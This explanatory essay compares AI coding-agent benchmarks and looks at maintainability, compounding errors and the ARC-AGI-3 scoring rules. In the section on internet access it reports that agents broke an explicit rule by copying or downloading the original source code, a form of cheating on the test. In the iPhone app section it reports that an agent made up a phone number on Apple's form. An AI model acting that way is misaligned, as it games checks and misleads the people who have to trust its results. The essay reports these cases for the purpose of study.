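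One reason for such a strict rule is that a MirrorCode agent that stored the answers to all the visible tests would pass about two thirds of the full set without having written a working program. Yang and colleagues also warn that one failed test can indicate a fundamental flaw, and that the share of tests passed is not a reliable guide to how much of the program works. They use partial scores only to compare models.

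But the rule hides how close the agents came. When MirrorCode agents fail, their programs typically pass at least 90% of the tests. A biologist who never uses the faulty date command could work with the rebuilt gotree, and a programmer could probably fix it much faster than write it from scratch. People find the rule hard to meet too. An engineer who tried some of the MirrorCode tasks by hand did not recall ever getting a perfect score.

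ProgramBench's 95% threshold is less strict, but it groups very different results together. A program with 770 tests can fail 38 of them and still count as almost solved. That label may cover both a program with one wrong output in an obscure command and a program missing a whole feature.

### Agents that stopped too early

Soon after ProgramBench came out, one of MirrorCode's developers suggested in an online discussion that the ProgramBench team wasn't getting the models to perform as well as they could, or had set unfair or impossible tasks, or both. The developer pointed out that Opus 4.6 had rebuilt almost every MirrorCode program up to gotree's size, while no model had rebuilt even the easiest ProgramBench program.

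Yang and colleagues had already concluded that their limits did not artificially constrain performance, because the agent handed in its program before reaching any limit in 98.1% of the runs. Their conclusion is convincing for most of the models, but less so for Opus 4.6, which ran out of time on 29 of the 200 programs.

But an agent that stops may still be able to do more. In Kang and colleagues' experiments with software flaws, agents achieved over 50% more when the researchers kept them going. On ProgramBench, GPT-5.4 stopped after an average of only 16 model calls per program, while Opus 4.7 averaged 93. GPT-5.4 usually wrote nearly all its code in one go, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed a file after creating it. Both agents had hours left to compare their programs with the originals.

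The MirrorCode scoring tool makes it harder to stop too soon, because the agent can see that its program is still failing. This may explain much of the difference between the two results. An agent can only correct mistakes it knows about, and a ProgramBench agent that has tried twenty inputs successfully may reasonably believe it has finished.

More work alone would probably not be enough. On ProgramBench, Sonnet 4.6 made five times as many calls as Opus 4.7 and cost seven times as much, but slightly fewer of its programs reached the 95% level. But the models differ, so the comparison doesn't show what Opus 4.7 could have done by continuing. Giving the same model a larger budget, with and without some of the tests, would show that more directly.

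Yang regards the search for hidden behaviour as part of the test. FFmpeg, a program for converting audio and video, handles so many formats that even an excellent programmer would fail without trying enough of them. Yang compares the search to Thomas Edison trying one metal after another. On this view, an agent that stops after a few inputs has a real weakness. ProgramBench is then a fair guide to what these models do when left alone with a program, but a poor guide to what they could do for a customer who sends back a list of errors.

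### Whether the tasks were fair

Program size doesn't explain the models' score of zero on ProgramBench. Half of its programs have fewer than about 8,600 lines of code, roughly half the length of gotree, and the shortest has 212. Some are enormous, such as FFmpeg and the database program SQLite, but the models also failed to complete the small ones.

ProgramBench's programs may still have been harder to copy. MirrorCode's developers checked their programs by hand and kept those that seemed feasible for a human engineer to rebuild under similar conditions. Yang and colleagues did not filter theirs this way. They argue that every ProgramBench task is solvable because the agent can run the original program on any input and see exactly what it does. They also think that deciding which details matter is too subjective. The eighth decimal place of a result may be irrelevant in one program but essential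 in another that calculates a satellite's path.

This argument shows that a solution exists, but not that anyone could find it in six hours. An agent can reproduce a hidden command only if it thinks to try it, whereas the agent that wrote the tests could see it in the source code. Yang and colleagues estimate that an average task could take a person or a team days, weeks or months, but they did not test any people.

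They did check all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented option or command. But a critic later reported that the tests for seqtk, a tool for biological sequence data, covered two commands missing from the documentation given to the agent.

Under an all-or-nothing rule, even rare mistakes of this kind would be serious. Suppose one test in a thousand, at random, depends on behaviour that no agent could reasonably discover. A program with 770 tests would then have a 54% chance of containing at least one such test, and a single one would make a perfect score practically impossible. Faulty tests are also common in other benchmarks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* judged about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro to be broken, partly because tests were too strict and instructions omitted necessary information.

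A few unfair tests can't explain the whole result, though. They would leave many programs just short of 100%, but even Opus 4.7 got only 3% of its programs past 95%. Either the agents missed a lot of behaviour they could have discovered, or unfair tests are much more common than Yang and colleagues' check suggests. The first seems more likely, given how early many agents stopped.

MirrorCode's choice of programs also limits what its scores mean. Companies often have old programs with poor documentation and strange, unplanned behaviour. An agent that can rebuild carefully chosen programs may do much worse on those. Nickcheng0921 objects that having a finished program to copy is unlike any software development except reverse engineering, and the objection applies to MirrorCode too. Most customers who want new software can't give the agent a working version of it.

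### Remembering the original code

MirrorCode's original programs are public, so the models may have seen their source code in training, which could make the scores too high. But this is a poor explanation for the gap between the tests, because ProgramBench uses public code too. Models could not rebuild either FFmpeg or SQLite on ProgramBench, even though both are among the best-known programs.

Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that models had memorised them. Models succeeded on several programs that passed the screen and failed on some that showed signs of memorisation. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results but can't rule out that it helped.

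A screen that looks only for copied text would miss some of this help, because two programs can do the same thing in the same way with hardly a line in common. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) study cases in which a model reproduces the logic of its training code but writes it differently, in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*.

Yang and colleagues tried to make memory less useful by requiring a different programming language from the original's. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, as one would expect if they had been relying on remembered code, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2% and the other models' scores hardly changed. The requirement also pushed more solutions into Python, in which some models seem to program better, so the experiment can't isolate the role of memory.

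### What happened with the internet open

An agent with internet access can look up the code instead of remembering it. Yang and colleagues gave four models unrestricted internet access but forbade them to search for the original source code. They then had nine AI judges read the record of each run and counted a run as cheating if at least five found a violation.

By this count, GPT-5 mini cheated on 1% of the tasks, Gemini 3 Flash on 20%, Opus 4.6 on 21% and Sonnet 4.6 on 36%. In most of these cases the agent looked up the source code. Some agents copied it from GitHub, where the projects are published. Others installed the program with a package manager, a tool for downloading software, and read the code that came with it.

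The exact rates are uncertain because the judges disagreed on 40 to 57% of the tasks for the three models that cheated most. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 had read the code of other software that the original program used, but not the program's own code. Five judges called this cheating and four did not. Yang and colleagues blocked the internet completely, which removed the most common way of cheating but also kept agents from using language manuals and other legitimate help. According to Snorkel AI (2026), the ProgramBench team later reported that agents still exploited loopholes with the internet blocked.

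MirrorCode runs the finished program in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original, so a wrapper that passes every command to the original won't work. Epoch AI tested the benchmark's defences by telling agents to get a high score by cheating, and none succeeded with the current set-up.

Counting the downloaded programs as successes would overestimate the agents' ability to build software. But downloading is sensible when a user only needs a working copy of an open-source program. In either case, an agent's willingness to break an explicit rule is a drawback, because the user then has to check how it got the result.

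### A few long files

Neither team's tests penalise untidy code. Yang and colleagues compared the original programs with the 207 rebuilt ones that passed at least 75% of their tests. The typical rebuilt program had 1,173 lines of code in 3 files, while the original had 3,068 lines in 15. The agents also wrote fewer, longer functions (the named blocks into which programmers divide code). Opus 4.7's programs had a median of 39 functions, compared with 133 in the originals.

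Shorter code is not necessarily worse. The rebuilt programs could fail up to a quarter of the tests, so some were probably shorter because they lacked features. Others may have left out code that the original needed for older computers or planned extensions. But a program in one long file can be difficult for several people to work on, and someone who wants to change one feature may have to understand much of the rest first.

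MirrorCode also leaves the structure of the program to the agent and scores only the output, so a high score isn't evidence that the code is easy to maintain. Yang thinks a model that solved 80% of ProgramBench with single Python files would have achieved something meaningful, but that "we can ask more out of the models". ProgramBench doesn't measure speed or memory use either, so a rebuilt program could produce the correct output every time and still be far too slow to replace the original.

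## Code that passes its tests but that maintainers would reject

A rebuilt program only has to behave like the original, but a patch for a shared software project also has to satisfy the maintainers, who decide which changes to merge. They will have to work with the code afterwards, so they may reject a patch that works. An outcome score can therefore badly overestimate how well a sloppy agent does this kind of job.

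### Tests compared with a full review

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares the two ways of judging a patch. It uses 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib-js and the Python testing tool hypothesis. The tasks had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them with a simple scaffold and without access to the original programmers' tests.

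The agent's patches passed all those tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 patches, each for a different task, and judged none fit to merge without changes. They looked for five kinds of defect, and every patch had at least three.

| Defect | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests written by the agent | 91% | 4 of 4 |
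| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 3 of 4 |
| Other quality problems, such as brittle or wordy code | 64% | 2 of 4 |

Four passing patches are too few to establish how often such patches are fit to merge. If half of all passing patches were fit to merge, there would still be a 6% chance of finding none among four. The table is more useful for the kinds of defect it lists. Apart from errors in the main function, these defects were roughly as common in patches that passed the tests as in patches that failed.

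"Not fit to merge" also covers patches that were nearly finished. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair one of the 15 patches, or 26 minutes if the patch had passed the tests. That implies about 48 minutes for a patch that had failed, which would still save some work compared with the 78 minutes that the maintainers had typically spent on a task.

But the estimates are very rough, and METR's staff made them by comparing each patch with the finished human version. A maintainer reviewing a patch for a new bug has no such version and must work out what is wrong with it. The tasks came from an earlier METR experiment, in which experienced developers worked more slowly when they used AI.

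### What maintainers would accept

METR (2026) then had four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. It asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Quality judgements are evidently noisy, and with so few patches the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. METR used the 68% as a baseline and divided the models' acceptance rates by it, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

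Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. It also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes half the time. The estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Neither figure is precise, because most of the benchmark's tasks are too similar in length.

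Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others failed to fix the bug or broke something else. Better tests could have caught many of these functional mistakes, so they are more a reason to improve the verifiers than to score elegance.

The choice of score also affects how much progress the models seem to have made. Claude Opus 4 was hardly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at writing patches that the maintainers accepted. But many more of its rejected patches passed the tests and had only quality problems, so its test score was clearly higher.

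METR expects that better prompting and set-ups could solve many of the remaining problems, and does not claim that agents are incapable of satisfying maintainers. It also warns that the result is not a fair comparison with human programmers, because they usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it, while the agents had only one attempt.

Overly strict tests, like those OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro, cause the opposite error. A test written to check one particular change may reject a different solution that is equally good. METR's maintainers found this problem in only one of the 27 issues for which they checked failed patches.

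Agents do better across GitHub as a whole. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects had merged 71% of about 33,600 patches from coding agents. Many of these patches were easier contributions, such as documentation changes, which projects merged 84% of the time. Many projects are also less demanding than the ones METR studied.

A merge doesn't always mean somebody has read the code carefully. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) looked at patches meant to make programs faster. Half of the agents' merged patches were accepted within 0.03 hours, or less than two minutes, compared with 2.65 hours for human patches.

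### What untidy code costs later

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a patch that works but that a maintainer would refuse. FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Its tasks and grading rules come from the maintainers of real projects. In one task, the agent has to create a helper function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of each long warning through the helper and printed the remaining lines directly.

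The user sees the same warning either way. But if a programmer later changed the helper to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning would go there, and the rest would still appear on the screen. The programmer would then have to find out why and correct every long warning in the program. No test of the program's present behaviour would detect this defect, because it has no effect until somebody changes the code.

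Newer models still have trouble with such requirements. On Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version from October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. A patch gets no points if it breaks any rule the maintainers consider essential. Some of the rules check thoroughness, such as whether an agent that fixes a bug also fixes the same bug in a similar place nearby.

The same two models lead the benchmark in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), with scores of 67.3% and 63.7%. Its grading also considers what a maintainer would refuse to merge. Agents typically took between 33 and 166 steps per run, depending on the model, but step counts had little relation to scores. An agent that works wastefully can still submit good code, so counting steps is a poor substitute for reading the patch.

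There is some evidence that agent patches cause more problems after a merge than human patches do. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5% of merged agent patches needed a confirmed fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for human patches (about 2.8%). The difference is real but small, and a month is too short to reveal most of the problems that poor design causes when people try to extend the code.

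Studies of the code itself have mixed results. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran an automatic checker on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. Most of the new problems it found were signs of poor design, while bugs were rarer but often severe. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* reports no significant difference in maintainability between agents' patches and human ones, although the agents' worst cases added more complexity. It measured maintainability by code length, number of functions and average complexity, and the two ways of printing a long warning would score almost the same on these measures.

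A single verdict on "AI code" may not be very useful. According to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), agents differ more from one another than from people on several measures of quality and maintenance. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that findings about how long agents' code lasts depend on how researchers measure it.

### Whether agents can clean up their own work

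A persistent agent could revise its patch until the maintainer is satisfied. This should work well for defects the agent can check itself. For example, most large projects have automatic formatting checks, which an agent can run as often as needed. Several of the defects in METR's 2025 comparison, such as missing documentation, would also be easy to point out.

Knowing whether its design suits the project is harder for an agent. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) examined 60 agent patches and the discussions about them. Patches succeeded when reviewers made concrete requests and the agent made changes that met them. Further changes helped only if they addressed the reviewers' concerns.

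The maintainer therefore has to verify the agent's work, which can take a long time. If a patch takes five rounds of review at ten minutes each, the maintainer spends 50 minutes on a job that might have taken 78 minutes without the agent. The agent costs little to run, but a test that counts only the final merge leaves out the time the maintainer spends on review.

In *SlopCodeBench* (March 2026), prompts that asked for better code improved the first version of agents' programs but did not stop the code from getting worse as the agents repeatedly extended it. The code became more repetitive, and more of its complexity ended up concentrated in a few places. Both problems grew faster than in a sample of human-run Python projects. Today's models may do better, and the benchmark didn't test agents that get a reviewer's comments and time set aside for cleaning up.

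Agents can also have trouble building on their own earlier code. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude agents built a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. The work took two weeks and cost about $20,000. The compiler could compile the Linux kernel and passed 99% of a demanding set of tests. But once it had grown to around 100,000 lines, the agents' bug fixes kept breaking things that had worked before. Untidy code may not have been the only cause, but further attempts no longer reliably improved the program.

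*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues instead that agents will replace people as reviewers. Developers would specify what they want and step in only when an agent is unsure or the stakes are high. It would then matter less if code were tedious for a person to read. METR considered whether AI programmers might manage without today's standards, but thought it somewhat unlikely, because good documentation and structure are useful in any large project. An agent reviewer that sometimes approved bad patches would have the same weakness as an unreliable test suite.

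### An iPhone app with a dead switch

To test an agent on a whole real-world job, Kapoor and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a computer and the necessary accounts, and told it to put a simple iPhone app in Apple's App Store. In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later, and it became available in the App Store.

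People had to step in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it had lost track of login details it already had. The total cost was about $1,000, but building and submitting the app took only $25 of that. The agent spent the rest repeatedly checking whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through, without being prompted, it found a cheaper way to check, and its running costs fell from $35 to $3 an hour.

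Apple published the app even though its sound switch does nothing and its picture in the store has obvious formatting errors. The agent also made up a phone number when one of Apple's forms asked for one. The agent succeeded if judged only by whether Apple published the app, but Kapoor and colleagues call such approval "a coarse signal of artifact quality".

They mainly wanted to know whether an agent could get an app through Apple's process, and Apple approved the app. They warned Apple four weeks before announcing the result, because spammers might use agents to submit apps in large numbers. A spammer can ignore the broken switch as long as Apple accepts the app. But one approval is weak evidence that an agent can write code that a company's programmers, or its agents, could keep adding features to for years.

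## Long tasks with unreliable steps

The agent that published the iPhone app lost track of its login details and couldn't continue until a person stepped in. An agent can make a mistake like that at many points in a long task. If any one mistake ends the attempt, even a fairly accurate agent has almost no chance of finishing.

### How errors compound

Suppose a task has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. If every step must be right and the steps are independent, the agent's chance of finishing is

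0.9^100 ≈ 0.000027

or 0.0027%, which is about one attempt in 38,000.

Now suppose the agent notices every error and may try each step up to three times. A step fails only if all three tries fail, which has a probability of 0.1^3, or 0.1%. The chance of finishing becomes

(1 − 0.1^3)^100 = 0.999^100 ≈ 0.90

The agent still gets about a tenth of its tries wrong, so it needs about 111 tries to get through the 100 steps. A tester who scored its individual actions would give it 90% either way.

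This calculation assumes that the agent notices every error, that its tries are independent, and that no error does lasting damage. Suppose instead that it can repair only a share r of its errors, because it overlooks the rest or can't undo them, and that any other error ends the attempt. A step then succeeds with probability

0.9 × (1 + 0.1r + (0.1r)^2)

| Share of errors the agent can notice and undo | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
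|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 99% | 81% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| None | 0.003% |

Recovery therefore has to be very good before it helps much on a task this long. Independence between attempts matters just as much, because an agent that gets one step wrong every time will never finish.

### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The models had to write out every move without using tools, and one illegal move made the answer wrong.

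Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight discs, which take 127 and 255 moves. Giving the models the solution method made almost no difference. The models also began to write less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning does not generalise beyond a certain complexity.

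*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. One objection, that the models had scored zero on River Crossing puzzles with no solution, was plainly correct. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, with rules about who may be together. Apple's versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three can't be solved, and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the same condition. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles in a revised version of their paper, but pointed out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and that the three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves.

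Lawsen also argued that the models ran into limits on the length of their answers. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 discs, so it can't explain failures at eight. Lawsen's first draft put the maximum at six or seven discs because of a mistaken assumption about what the models write down. In the corrected reply, Lawsen suggests that models choose to cut long lists short, and quotes one that said it was stopping to keep the answer from getting too long.

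That may account for some failures, but a model that only stopped early would leave a correct but unfinished list of moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight discs and within the first 100 of about 1,000 with ten.

A constant error rate doesn't fit the results either. The five-disc puzzle takes 31 moves, so a model that got one move in 40 wrong would solve it less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. Its error rate must have been higher on the larger puzzles, even on their early moves.

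Lawsen's remaining objection matters most for agents. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, they nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens to cover 32,767 moves, though there were too few trials for a precise success rate. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test whether models can reason through a sequence of steps, and that running a well-known program wouldn't show this. Forbidding tools is reasonable for that purpose, but it means the scores are little evidence of what an agent with a command line can do.

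Later work supports both sides. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi in tests of newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) had models reconstruct a logical formula one term at a time. The models became much worse at finding the next term as the formula grew, even though the researchers gave them all the correct earlier terms. Neither small nor leading models showed this collapse when they could write and run code.

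### Small gains and longer tasks

A model's accuracy on single steps can seem to be levelling off while the length of task it can finish is still growing quickly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the compounding formula around to show why. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects an error, the longest task it can finish with probability s has about

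H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For a 50% chance of finishing, this gives about 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. The last improvement is less than one percentage point, but it makes the possible task ten times as long.

Sinha and colleagues tested this without requiring planning or knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then gave them words and had them keep a running total of the numbers. When each answer could cover many words, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the steps were independent, GPT-5 would be about 99.99% accurate per step and Claude about 99.95%. A test of single steps would show almost no difference between these two models, although GPT-5 could handle a task five times as long.

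In practice the steps were not independent. When models received one word per turn and had to answer without reasoning first, nearly all got the first turn right. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

This happened partly because the models were reading their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was fully correct, but errors made them less accurate too.

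This effect could seriously harm a persistent agent, because its record fills up with failed attempts. Starting over would clear that record, which may be one reason the older agents in METR's comparison with human experts did better with many short attempts. But the effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models that reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Today's leading agents also reason before they act, so the problem may matter less for them, although the Qwen3 models were only keeping a running total, which is much simpler than repairing a server.

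Asking models to check their earlier answers helped less than one might expect, because the checks could fail too. Some models used up their available text on the checks, and others made new arithmetic mistakes in them.

### A million moves without an error

Engineers often build reliable systems out of unreliable parts by adding error correction. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this approach to solve a Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. Their system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning. The model got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong, so it would have made about 1,000 mistakes without error correction.

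The system divided the puzzle into single moves and used separate model calls for each one. Each call received little more than the current position and the strategy, and the system chose the move by a vote among the answers. It threw out answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, because these were more likely to be wrong.

Nobody told the system whether a move was correct, so the vote took the place of a verifier. Three independent answers that are each wrong one time in 1,000 will all be wrong only one time in a billion. Over a million moves, the chance that this happens at least once is about 0.1%. Real errors are not perfectly independent, and Meyerson and colleagues found a few moves that were much harder than the others for no obvious reason, including one that took 18 rounds of voting.

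Voting had brought only marginal gains in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task. A likely reason for the difference is that their models had access to the whole record, including earlier mistakes, while Meyerson and colleagues' system started every move from a clean description of the position.

The result depended heavily on Meyerson and colleagues supplying the strategy and deciding in advance what counted as a step. In this puzzle, the position and the last move contain everything needed to choose the next move, and it is easy to see whether two answers agree. The researchers describe their result as a test of execution, not of the insight needed to find a plan. It shows that a model with a persistent error rate can carry out an extremely long plan, but it is much weaker evidence about jobs such as finding a way into a network, where nobody knows the steps beforehand.

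Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that the same approach works much less well on Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, in which two rows of pieces must swap places. OpenAI's o4-mini was almost always right on most moves, but it got a few wrong more than half the time. When a wrong answer is the most common one, extra votes make it more likely to win. With voting on single moves, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces on each side and 16% with 12. When the model could also look several moves ahead to notice whether a move led to trouble, it solved 76% with 13.

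Hard moves like these can make average accuracy misleading. The puzzle with 13 pieces on each side takes 195 moves. A model that always gets one particular move wrong and the other 194 right has a step accuracy of 99.5% but never solves the puzzle. If it were equally likely to err on every move, it would have a 37% chance of solving the puzzle at the same accuracy.

### Do AI agents have a half-life?

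The philosopher Toby Ord applied the idea of compounding errors to real agent tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). METR had estimated each agent's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Ord suggested that an agent might have a constant chance of failing for every minute of human work a task contains, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If h is the time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

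0.5^(t/h)

Agents are likely to fail more often on longer tasks, partly because those tasks have more steps, any of which could end the attempt. A model based on this idea predicts that an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its time horizon. The model fitted METR's data reasonably well.

Ord withdrew the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of the data had allowed the failure rate to change over the course of a task:

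0.5^((t/h)^k)

The rate is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Estimates of k were below 1 for every model, and were about 0.6 for most AI agents and about 0.37 for people. The table shows the success rates these values imply for agents and people with the same time horizon.

| Length of task | Constant rate | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
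| A tenth of the time horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the time horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the time horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Agents therefore did better than simple compounding predicts on very long tasks, and worse on short ones. This could be because they recover from errors, or because an agent that gets through the difficult beginning of a task is likely to finish it, but the pattern alone does not establish either.

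But differences between tasks could produce the same curve. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of ten minutes and the other half have one of ten hours. In the riskier half, the agent fails almost every task that takes several hours, so its success on long tasks depends almost entirely on the safer half and falls slowly with length. The failure rate seems to decline even though it is constant within each task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that it is impossible to tell from curves like those fitted to METR's data whether the failure rate falls, stays constant or rises during a task. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another explanation that fits the data about as well. It treats the length of a task as a difficulty rating, like a chess player's rating, and doesn't assume a chain of steps.

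Zhao also tested whether the first part of a long task is as easy as the same steps on their own. The small reasoning model Qwen3-8B worked through chains of simple calculations in which each result fed into the next. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, doubling the task from 48 steps to 96 lowered success on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to have caused the largest part of the drop.

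A tester therefore can't predict success on long tasks by compounding the step accuracy measured on short ones, even when the agent never recovers from its errors. In Zhao's experiments, that calculation would have overestimated success on long tasks.

### When step accuracy predicts success

Successful agents have often recovered from errors. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) examined successful runs on 36 command-line tasks. In about four out of ten, the agent made an error and then diagnosed and repaired it. Those runs would have failed if any error had ended the attempt.

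Agents recover best when they receive a signal that a step has failed. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival world, most agents eventually got past explicit error messages, even if it took a very long time. One model placed its buildings with seven successful commands after 468 were rejected for invalid sites, a success rate of about 1.5%. The same agents had more trouble with jobs that needed several steps in the right order when they got no message that they had left one out.

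Unannounced errors are also the main problem in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which tested six agents on long office-style jobs across several computer programs. Without a hint, the agents noticed 20 to 38% of the errors that had put their work on the wrong track, and noticing them took 9 to 42 further steps on average. GPT-5.5 completed 85% of the jobs when it started afresh, but recovered from fewer than a quarter of the failures. These figures probably understate how well agents notice errors, because the study concentrated on work that had already gone wrong and so left out many mistakes that agents had quickly fixed.

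An unnoticed error can also spoil later steps. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that carried on as if a failed command had worked, so their picture of the computer's state became less and less accurate. By the time such an agent discovers the problem, it may have dozens of steps to undo.

Step accuracy is therefore a good predictor of success on long tasks when the agent can't detect its errors or can't undo them, as when it sends a payment to the wrong account. It predicts success poorly when a compiler, test suite or error message exposes each mistake and the agent can easily try again. This is mostly the case in AISI's cyber ranges, where a failed command usually wastes only tokens.

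The share of steps an agent gets wrong and never repairs better predicts whether it will finish a long task than the share it gets wrong. An agent that makes an error on 1% of its steps and never notices has a 37% chance of finishing a task of 100 steps. The sloppy agent from the beginning of this section makes ten times as many errors, but it leaves only 0.1% of all steps unrepaired, so it has a 90% chance of finishing the same task.

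## ARC-AGI-3, a test that penalises wasted actions

An agent that makes many mistakes can still finish a long task if it notices and repairs them. ARC-AGI-3 is designed to give such an agent a low score. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released the test in March 2026. It consists of small computer games without instructions and counts the moves a player needs to discover the rules and win.

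### The games

The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, the player has to find out that it should turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The first level is easy enough that pressing keys at random sometimes wins.

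ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. Anyone can play 25 of them. The foundation keeps the other 110 private, using half to test companies' models and half for a contest. The private games are considerably harder.

About ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation used only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that every game met this threshold. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, and people finished the whole game in 145 (42%) of them.

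### The scoring formula

If a typical person completes a level in h actions and the agent needs a actions, then

level score = (h / a)²

up to a maximum of 115%. Here h is the median among the people who completed the level. A level that the agent doesn't complete scores zero. The game score is a weighted average in which the second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels the agent completed. The final score is the average over all games.

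An agent that completes every level of every game with three times the human number of actions scores (1/3)², or 11%.

| Actions compared with a typical person | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| The same number | 100% |
| 1.5 times as many | 44% |
| 2 times | 25% |
| 3 times | 11% |
| 5 times | 4% |
| 10 times | 1% |

The last row is theoretical in official tests because the foundation saves money by stopping an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

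A second agent might play as efficiently as a person but get stuck on the third level of every game. If each game has six levels, it scores (1 + 2)/21, or 14%, which is higher than the score of the agent that finishes everything at a third of human efficiency.

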